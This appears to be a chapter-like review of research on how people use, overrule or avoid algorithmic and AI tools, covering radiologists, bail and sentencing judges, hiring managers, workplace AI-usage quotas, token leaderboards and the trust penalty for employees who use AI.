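Instead of simply following or ignoring an AI's prediction, a radiologist can weigh it alongside other evidence, but doing this well is hard. In the experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues described earlier, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and overlooked how much of the AI's information they already had. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that AI predictions can make radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances.

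A hypothetical example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose a fifth of similar patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, bringing the chance to 50%. On its own, the AI's prediction would also multiply the odds by four. If the AI is responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the chance is still 50%. If it has independent evidence, the odds rise to 4 to 1, a chance of 80%.

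A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it too little weight might multiply the odds by only two. She would then put the chance at 67% in both cases, which is too high when the AI used only the shadow and too low when it used other information as well. Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce the second error but increase the first, so she needs to know what information the AI used.

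Amin and colleagues build a model in which people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, because the harm from double counting exceeds the value of the AI's extra information. A stronger AI can add enough new information to outweigh the harm. If the overlap is high, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone. A hospital that buys an accurate system for its radiologists could therefore get worse diagnoses even if the radiologists read every prediction carefully.

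### Paying people to use their own judgment

The 180 online participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves. There were three pay schemes, each with the same maximum payout of £1.80:

- With no bonus, participants earned 6p for every correct answer.
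- With a flat bonus, they earned 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had classified the photograph themselves.
- With a targeted bonus, they earned 3p for a correct answer and another 6p if they had classified the photograph themselves, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

The last row of the table multiplies the photographs completed by the share correct, so it is approximate.

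| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point but reduced the number of photographs completed by 7%. Compared with no bonus, it led to about one fewer correct answer and one fewer wrong answer per person. An employer would gain only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. Participants with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental workload, which explained about a quarter of the drop in completed photographs.

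The accuracy gain was largest, at about seven points, on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI. However, the evidence for any gain is weak. The overall difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be well within chance with 60 people in each group, although it was highly significant in the paper's weighted tests. Accepted answers fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations, so the bonuses clearly affected whether people accepted an answer.

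Participants who pressed the button to classify a photograph themselves did not always think independently. With the flat bonus, they chose to classify a photograph themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% with no bonus. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it to collect the money. An employer who counted accepted answers would have concluded that the flat bonus had nearly eliminated overreliance, even though accuracy had fallen slightly. These participants' clicks exaggerated how much they worked without the AI, much as Marta's clicks exaggerate her use of the fraud program.

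The experiment fixed the maximum payout, so it did not test the contracting paradox, in which a better AI requires a larger bonus to keep people checking it.

### From the laboratory to a job

The findings on missed failures probably apply to real work better than the findings on bets do. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, and people would probably miss a larger share of the failures with an aid that fails once in a thousand cases. Professional pilots make the same kinds of error, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. But a student's partner in a simulator is a poor substitute for a trained co-pilot, so the finding that pairs did no better than people working alone is weak evidence about experienced crews.

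In the betting experiments, ignoring the aid cost participants pocket money but took no extra time. A claims handler with sixty files to clear by five spends time on every claim she decides herself, and a quota may force her to rely on the aid. Workload should therefore make disuse rarer at work than in these experiments. High stakes could have the opposite effect. Dzindolet and colleagues expected disuse to be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

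Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw at most 15 of the model's forecasts before they bet. Months of experience could correct a hasty judgment if operators learn how their cases turned out. In a later experiment with the contrast detector, feedback on its superior performance reduced disuse. Without such feedback, operators may settle into a habit. In John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Once they had put part of the plant under manual or automatic control, they rarely changed the setting during that session, even after a failure.

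Fear of losing one's job is the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Dietvorst and colleagues noticed that people bet on the model more readily when the alternative was another participant's forecasts rather than their own, and suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. But they were comparing separate experiments, and the participants risked only their pride and a few dollars. A handler who expects the fraud program to take her job has a reason to want it to fail, even if she thinks it is accurate.

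## Natural experiments on judges and hiring managers who can overrule an algorithm

Courts and employers often adopt a prediction tool to make decisions more accurate or consistent, but leave the final say to a professional. They hope she will follow the tool in ordinary cases and overrule it when she knows something it leaves out. Economists have tested this hope with natural experiments, in which people happen to handle similar cases differently because of a staff rota, a cutoff score or a change of rules. The decisions in these studies sent people to jail or gave them work, so the stakes were much higher than in a laboratory experiment.

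### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends that a judge release 80 of 100 defendants until their trials and detain the other 20. The judge also releases 80, but she detains ten people the algorithm would have released and releases ten it would have detained. Three of the ten she releases against its recommendation commit crimes. Whether she chose badly depends on how many of the ten she detains against its recommendation would have committed crimes if released. If one would have, her changes lead to two extra offenders. If five would have, her changes prevent two. The number can't be determined from the records, because those ten people were in jail.

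Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it affects most decisions that screen people in or out. An employer, for instance, never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Released defendants may not show how often detained defendants with the same scores would have committed crimes. If one in ten of the released did, the rate among the detained could still be different, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the algorithm ignores, such as a threat to a witness. Knowledge of this kind is supposed to justify an override. When judges have it, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers. An exact answer requires assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between the judge's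 choices and the outcomes.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation, which was to detain in about 16% of cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

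A judge may override an algorithm simply because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, which says nothing about her skill at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Both rates count only released defendants. If the result is positive, the judge picked worse people to release than the algorithm would have.

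The algorithm's misconduct rate depends partly on how the people whom judges detained would have behaved if released. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues used the rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The cases of a judge who released nearly everyone with low scores therefore showed how such defendants behave when free. Where no judge had released everyone, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to 100%. Without the rota, the data would have been consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%.

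An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. The journal version (2025) reports the same shares. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate, with much less certainty, that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random. Misconduct was 15.9% among the 83% of defendants who were released, and by extrapolation it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have misbehaved, which would be odd because the judges detained high-scoring defendants more often, and high scorers who were released misbehaved more than low scorers did. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points for the detained because that group is small, so they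 may well have been as risky as the people released. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, but they seem to have paid attention to different things. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Years of experience made no detectable difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

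These judges had little chance to learn anything that was not in the written report. They generally decided from it, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The results may not apply to professionals who spend an hour with each person.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment in Wisconsin that compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk score. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The score was also harsher. In about a fifth of cases, it recommended cash bail when the judge, working without it, released people on a signature.

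Both studies could be right, because an algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its designers set the threshold for detention too low. The Wisconsin study evaluated the score's actual recommendations, so it counted demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well as an error. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in harshness.

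### Managers who make exceptions to a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule it. They compared managers who had similar pools of applicants, because no one could observe how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

Suppose two managers each have four jobs to fill and ten applicants, of whom the test recommends four. One manager hires those four. The other hires two of them and two lower-ranked applicants who impressed her at the interview. If she saw something the test missed, her four workers should do at least as well on average as her colleague's. But Hoffman and colleagues found that the more often managers appeared to overrule the test, the worse their hires did, judged mainly by how long they stayed in the job. The researchers conclude that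 managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more.

The average could still include some good exceptions, and perhaps some managers who are good at making them. An unpleasant workplace could also produce the same pattern, because the strongest applicants may turn the job down and those who accept may soon leave. Its manager would then seem to have overruled the test and chosen badly, even if she had offered the job to the right people. Comparing similar pools of applicants does not by itself rule this out.

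Managers may say they overruled the algorithm to hire someone who would fit in with the team. The results count against their judgment if fitting in makes people stay. But if it mainly helps colleagues work together, a measure of the new worker alone would leave out the benefit.

### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who had one legal aim, judges who sentence people after conviction have several. In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article on risk scores in sentencing, the state adopted such a score to offset these longer sentences by locking up fewer nonviolent offenders. It aimed to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison.

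The algorithm was a worksheet on which a probation officer or prosecutor added up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. From July 2002, if the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative sentence, but judges could ignore the recommendation. The alternative could be probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter term in jail.

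Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the risk score but that it brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Their evidence that judges responded comes from comparing similar defendants on either side of the cutoff below which the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration. In the 2019 working paper, those just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above. Their sentences were about 1.75 months shorter, compared with an average of 10.7 months, according to the online appendix to the 2024 article. Yet some judges had little regard for the tool, and one told researchers in an earlier study, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges followed only 44% of all the recommendations for an alternative.

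Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing defendants eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Across 64,675 cases, the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison rose by one percentage point relative to the others, and the share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 points. Neither change was statistically significant. In the working paper, judges seem to have reacted to an empty box as well as to a ticked one, giving high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones.

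This comparison avoids the selective-labels problem by counting new convictions among all defendants, including those in prison. It can therefore show the policy's overall effect, but not whether a particular override was right. Stevenson and Doleac did not estimate how much crime would have risen or fallen if judges had always followed the score, because they would have had to guess what prisoners would have done if free.

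The score was not very accurate, so judges could not lose much accuracy by overruling it. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would rate the reoffender as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more data, but it reached only 59%.

The judges systematically departed from the score by giving young defendants shorter sentences. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only nine. Yet defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. This gap hardly changed when Stevenson and Doleac also accounted for their own model's estimate of risk, so the judges do not seem to have been correcting errors in the score. They were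 more probably following the long legal tradition of treating young people as less culpable.

The appendix also simulates what would have happened if judges had followed the box. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance of incarceration after the score was introduced.

| | Eligible defendants, compared with ineligible ones | Eligible defendants under 23, compared with older ones |
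|---|---|---|
| What judges actually did | +1 | +4 |
| All low-risk defendants avoid incarceration | −19 | +12 |
| The same, but those facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 | +8 |

If judges had followed the algorithm's recommendations, they would have freed the cells the legislature wanted emptied. The second row of the table assumes that nobody gets a longer sentence than the judge actually gave. In that scenario, young defendants fall further behind older ones because the score rates fewer of them as low-risk, so most of the people who avoid jail are older.

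### Mistakes or other aims

An override that the adopting organisation counts as an error may be a success by the professional's own measure. If professionals simply predict badly, their overrides should do badly on any reasonable measure, but if they have another aim, their overrides should follow a pattern that serves it.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether their bail judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its harm to society. The weaker judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too. Error therefore explains most of these judges' overrides better than different goals do. In Virginia, judges' leniency towards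 young defendants fits the explanation that they had different goals from the algorithm.

An override made for another aim can still be unfair. In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022), however, studied a tool that helps child-abuse hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. They found that the workers' decisions had much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the tool alone would have produced. Discretion can therefore widen or narrow such gaps, depending on who uses it and what the algorithm would have done instead.

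Professionals may also want to protect themselves from blame. Virginia introduced a second score to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, but sentences for rape then fell by about 24%, according to the 2019 working paper. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gave them a second opinion to cite if someone they had sentenced leniently reoffended.

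Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found similar behaviour among bail judges when only some cases came with a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of the study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that the predictions had not changed. So the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk, but they may have expected less blame for a mistake.

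Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Virginia's legislature and judges never fully shared an aim. The legislature wanted to free prison beds, but many judges cared more about culpability, and the legislature left them with both formal and real authority over each sentence. The firms in the hiring study probably had more in common with their managers, since both lose when a new worker soon quits. But a manager with a shift to fill tomorrow may prefer someone who can start at once to someone who will stay for two years.

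## Field studies of workers told to use AI

The judges and hiring managers who overruled an algorithm were free to do so, but some employers now give their staff less choice about AI tools. They set usage quotas, rank people by how much they use the tools, or consider usage in appraisals. They hope to overcome people's reluctance to try something useful, but they usually measure how often people open the tool or how much text they send it.

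### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on a rule telling workers to use AI comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's AI assistant between March and December 2025. The assistant answers questions using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

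The company opened the assistant to all its non-production staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of them had sent it any queries. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees got a formal warning the first time they missed the target, and those who kept missing it faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

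Many employees tried the assistant for the first time after this order. By the end of April, 46% of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June, 59.1% had. The quota began everywhere at the same time, so there is no group without a quota for comparison, and some employees would have tried a month-old tool anyway. But three times as many people had used it after one month of the quota as after one month without it, so the quota probably caused much of the increase.

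Much of the use that followed was for show. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. If they had used it only when it helped them, their totals would have varied more. Use also rose late in the month, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7 to 8% on each of the last few days.

Gong and colleagues used an AI model to sort the queries by content, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. They found that 31% of queries under the 200-query target either repeated one of the employee's own earlier queries word for word or had nothing to do with work. The repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which suggests that many were meant to meet the target rather than to get a better answer. The true share of padding may well be higher than 31%,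 because that figure excludes old queries resubmitted with one word changed and work questions whose answers the employee already knew.

Other employees ignored the quota. In the average branch, only about a third ever came within 20 queries of the target during the first few months, and by the end of June about 41% had still not sent a query.

The size of the fine may help explain both the padding and the neglect. The fine was 200 yuan for missing 200 queries, or one yuan a query, which is roughly what the average employee earned in a minute. Someone who cared only about the fine would therefore send queries that took less than a minute each. Pasting in an old question takes a few seconds, while thinking of a useful one and reading the answer takes longer, so the fine gave employees enough reason to pad their queries but too little to learn to use the assistant well.

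### Cutting the quota

Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without having looked at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches treated the new target as binding and others waited for instructions. Nineteen branches adopted the new target in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old one all year.

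Because of this muddle, Gong and colleagues could estimate the effect of the cut with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employees at each of two branches send an average of 120 queries in June. One branch then cuts its target, and its average falls to 85 in August. The other keeps its target, and its average falls to 115, perhaps because August is a quiet month. The first branch's average fell by 35, but it would presumably have fallen by 5 anyway, so the method attributes a fall of 30 to the cut.

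With 42 branches and ten months of data, the same comparison becomes an equation:

queries = employee's usual level + month's effect + β × (1 if the branch has cut its target, otherwise 0) + chance

The first term removes lasting differences between people, and the second removes anything that affects the whole company in a given month. With both removed, β is the estimated effect of the cut. The table gives the estimates of β, with rough 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

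| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the cut | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −40 to −17 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −32 to −20 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | −12 to +6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +14% |

The total number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. This is consistent with people running out of useful questions before they reach the target. An employee with 40 useful questions a month has to invent 160 more to reach a target of 200 but only 60 to reach 100, and she asks the 40 useful ones in both cases.

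The quota cut may also have reduced useful queries, since the estimated range for work-related queries includes a loss of up to 12. When Gong and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in each branch, the estimated loss grew and became borderline significant. However, the number of queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month. Even people who had tried the assistant before the quota sent fewer repeated or off-task queries after the cut, so the higher target had led some willing users to send unnecessary queries to meet it.

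The main weakness of the comparison is that branches decided for themselves when to switch. The method assumes that, without the cut, employees' usage and sales would have changed in the same way in branches that switched and branches that did not. That assumption may fail if managers who act promptly on a memo are also quicker to fix other things. Gong and colleagues found no sign that usage or sales were already diverging before branches switched, and the branches' earlier characteristics did not predict when they would switch. But with 27 branches that switched and 15 that never did, such checks can miss fairly large differences. Before the cut, employees averaged 88 queries a month in the branches that switched and 67 in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

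These checks also cannot detect any other change that happened in a branch at the moment it switched. This is not a serious worry for the results on queries, because in each branch the cluster of employees at exactly 200 queries moved to 100 when that branch changed its target, and it is hard to think of anything else that would have caused this.

The rise in sales is more doubtful. Gong and colleagues had sales figures for just over 500 people in eight branches. The estimate held up when they dropped any one branch, but it seems too large for the time saved. If the sales staff cut their queries about as much as everyone else, and each query took two minutes, they gained an hour a month, less than 1% of their working time. They may have saved that hour during the end-of-month rush, when they needed it most, or they may have started asking better questions. Better management in the branches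 that switched could also have raised sales. The result is good evidence that the cut in queries did not hurt sales, but weaker evidence that it increased them by 7%.

The quota may still have been useful. If the company had relied on volunteers, most of its staff might not have tried the assistant for a long time, and people can hardly judge whether a tool is useful without trying it. However, getting people to start probably did not require a target as high as 200, since first use rose briefly when branches switched to 100. A company might do better by requiring a few serious attempts and then dropping the quota, but no branch tried this. Gong and colleagues warn that a target can also be too low to get people past the initial effort of learning.

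### Token leaderboards

Technology companies often count tokens instead of queries. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models by the token. Using AI heavily to raise one's token count is called "tokenmaxxing".

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that covered more than 85,000 staff and listed the 250 heaviest AI users, according to *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu that draws on American press reports. The top users received titles such as "Token Legend". Neither Mark Zuckerberg nor the company's chief technology officer, who had urged engineers to use AI without limit, made the top 250. The board recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, of which the top user accounted for about 281 billion. At $5 per million tokens, the top user's tokens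 would have cost over $1.4 million, though Meta has not published what it paid. The board closed two days after the press reported on it.

Amazon had a similar ranking, Kirorank, which scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon paid for the computing. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment* that the company closed Kirorank in May 2026. A senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon said the ranking had never been a formal or approved tool.

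These reports show that some people inflated their scores, but not how many. They also suggest that a ranking can lead to more waste than a quota. At the medical-device company, nearly everyone who reached the target stopped soon afterwards, because queries beyond the 220th earned them nothing. On a leaderboard, every extra token may move someone past a colleague, so there is no natural place to stop. Agents also make padding nearly effortless, because an employee can leave one running all night at the employer's expense but has to type or paste each chatbot query.

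Even an unofficial ranking can worry people when jobs are at risk. In May 2026, Meta announced that it would lay off nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its staff. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had considered token use and other measures of AI activity when choosing whom to lay off. They said that the software kept scoring people on sick or parental leave, which lowered their scores. Meta denied wrongdoing and said that people had made the decisions. A judge refused to halt the layoffs, and the main dispute was awaiting arbitration when Huxiu published its article that month. An employee who believes the allegation has a reason to keep an agent running to raise their token use, whether or not the allegation is true.

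### Why employers count what they do not value

Managers know that these counts are poor measures. In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers, introduced by Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president. The memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), gives the company's reasons for counting tokens anyway. Token counts are ready the same day and need no judgment. Amazon would rather measure long-term results, but these come late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. For example, if a feature ships early, the AI may have helped, or the feature may have been easier than expected.

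The memo calls such measures "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complex. It still defends using them carefully because they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". According to the memo, teams that use AI most have become more productive, and those that do not are falling behind.

This correlation is weaker support than it seems. Good teams may take up new tools sooner. If so, pushing a weak team to use more tokens would not make it a good one. A correlation can also disappear once people have a reason to inflate the count. At the medical-device company, a count of all queries would have hidden that sales staff tended to sell more in months when they sent more work-related queries, and less in months when they sent more repeated or off-task ones.

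Gong and colleagues link the problem to the management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. The usual remedy is to measure something closer to what the employer wants. Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments", a measure of engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and Tilo reports that the company aims to have more than 80% of its developers use AI every week. A weekly target at least gives developers no reason to inflate the number of times they use AI.

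The memo also advises managers to ask why teams at the 10th percentile of AI use are not using it effectively, and to check whether those at the 90th percentile are delivering correspondingly more. Engineers who find that AI does not help their work should document the reasons, and the memo says this will be treated as "a finding, not a failing". If managers keep that promise, engineers can report that a tool is bad instead of pretending to use it, and Amazon can learn something it could not learn from token counts. But the memo also says that people who do not adopt AI are falling behind, and it does not say whether usage affects formal reviews or promotions. Engineers may therefore find it safest to keep their token counts up and not report the problem.

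### Relying on AI less when someone is watching

Some workers may instead worry that relying on AI will make them look bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this with a field experiment on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. He hired 450 people to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and ovens. The workers chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

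The job paid $10, and a human-resources specialist would help decide who got a second job at twice the pay. A third of the workers knew that the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. The rest knew that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist would judge them solely on how accurate they were likely to be if they repeated the task with the same AI, so they had little reason to hide their use of it.

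| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees AI use |
|---|---|---|
| All answers switched to the AI's | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Answers switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers who knew that the evaluator could see their AI use spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The result was about the same as if someone had randomly cancelled some of their changes to those answers.

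Almog explains their behaviour with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the worker's first answer is right and κ the chance that the AI's is. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise AI use, she switches only when

p < κ − λ

where λ is the size of the penalty, expressed as the amount of accuracy that would make up for it. Almog later rehired some of the workers and asked them to score other people's records, and their scores give an idea of its size. They added about one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI use, which makes λ about 0.36. They did this although their own bonus depended on how accurate a person they rated highly would be. A worker who expects such a penalty will follow an AI that is right 85% of the time only if she is less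 than 49% sure of her own answer. If she is 60% sure, she will keep it, even though switching would greatly improve her chance of being right.

The same rule applies when an employer rewards AI use, but λ is then negative. If the reward is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is 90% sure of her answer will drop it in favour of one from an AI that is right 85% of the time. In this model, any reward or penalty for relying on the AI makes the final answers less accurate, so the employer gets the best results by judging only the answers.

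Almog also investigated what the workers feared. After the task, he let them choose one trait for him to praise in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would not mention AI use, 12% chose confidence in their own judgment. When it would mention whether they had used AI more or less than average, 26% did. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Almog had reminded the second group that heavy AI use might concern future employers. However, when he asked workers directly which trait was most important to show in AI-assisted work, they ranked confidence in their judgment first, ahead of effort and skill.

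Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose AI use was visible by telling them that the evaluator already knew about their strong records on Upwork. They held back from using AI just as much as the other half. Some said that this had raised the evaluator's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Being watched explains only part of the reluctance. A worker who accepted every AI recommendation would have got about 85% of the answers right. Workers whose AI use was private scored about six points lower than that, and those whose use was visible scored a further 2.7 points lower. Most of the disuse therefore had other causes, such as overconfidence. In most jobs, supervisors also cannot see how often someone changes her mind after consulting an AI. But they judge people on vaguer qualities than accuracy, so workers may have more to fear from appearing dependent on a machine.

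### Supervisors who distrust AI users

Workers' fears about their supervisors seem to be well founded. In a series of experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and his colleagues told supervisors whether an employee had used AI, then asked whether they would trust the employee's report. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that supervisors trusted the report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. The quality of the report did not affect their judgment. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the distrust also harmed employees' career evaluations.

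Some of this distrust may be reasonable. A report that took an hour to write shows that someone spent an hour thinking about the subject, whereas an AI can produce a report that nobody has checked. Supervisors who have received a lot of unedited AI text have reason to be wary of more. A supervisor who could read the report and test a few of its claims would probably rely less on knowing how the employee produced it.

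Accounts of the research disagree about whether company policy removes the penalty for using AI. Tangermann writes that it persists even where employers encourage AI use, but Dolan reports that it holds unless company policy explicitly encourages AI. בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר* on the Israeli science site Hayadan, adds that merely permitting AI does not remove the penalty, while encouraging it weakens the penalty until it is no longer statistically significant. A smaller penalty could still exist, which may explain why the accounts differ. This suggests that employers can protect AI users at least partly by openly encouraging AI, but not by merely allowing it.

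Workers can also protect themselves by keeping quiet about using AI. Schilke and Reimann's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which people who disclosed their AI use were trusted less. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* reports that workers who mistrust their organisation are less open about using AI. Employers may therefore know least about AI use where their relations with staff are worst.

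### Rejecting a machine that works

Workers may also avoid using a machine because of what it could do to their jobs. Lanteri, Cappuccio and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in a blog post for the London School of Economics. An airbase gives its ground crew a robot that carries bulky parts across a long hangar. After a few weeks of apparently flawless service, the crew have almost stopped using it, and some have tried to sabotage it.

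When investigators ask why, the crew say they find the robot useful and reliable, and feel some sympathy for it. But when they carried parts themselves, they used to meet the team at the other end of the hangar, and they expect the two teams to drift apart if robots take over for good. They also fear that more robots would make them redundant, although the airbase has no such plan. Some managers think it is wrong to give a machine this kind of responsibility.

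Lanteri and colleagues call the missing attitude "tolerance", and argue that it depends more on people's beliefs about machines in general, and their effect on work and society, than on experience with a particular machine. If an adopter asked the crew only whether the robot worked well and was easy to use, the answers would be favourable but would not explain why it stood idle. The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

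The label could also mislead an adopter into trying to fix the crew's attitude. Lanteri and colleagues recommend training, openness and gradual introduction, but also involving employees and addressing their concerns about their jobs. The crew in the story are worried about two things that management controls, and it could address them by guaranteeing the crew's jobs for some years and giving the two teams another reason to meet. If the crew then used the robot, the problem would have been the terms on which it was introduced. If they still refused, a general dislike of robots would be a better explanation. Workers also avoid AI at their desks for a related reason, mentioned by Gong and colleagues. They fear that showing what it can do will put their own jobs at risk, and a query quota does nothing to reduce that fear.

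### One employer, two opposite incentives

An employer can both demand AI use and penalise it. Executives or a central office usually set the quota for it, while a worker's supervisor judges her reports and recommends her for promotion. If the supervisor shares the distrust that Meyers and colleagues found, using AI improves the worker's standing with whoever set the quota but harms it with her supervisor.

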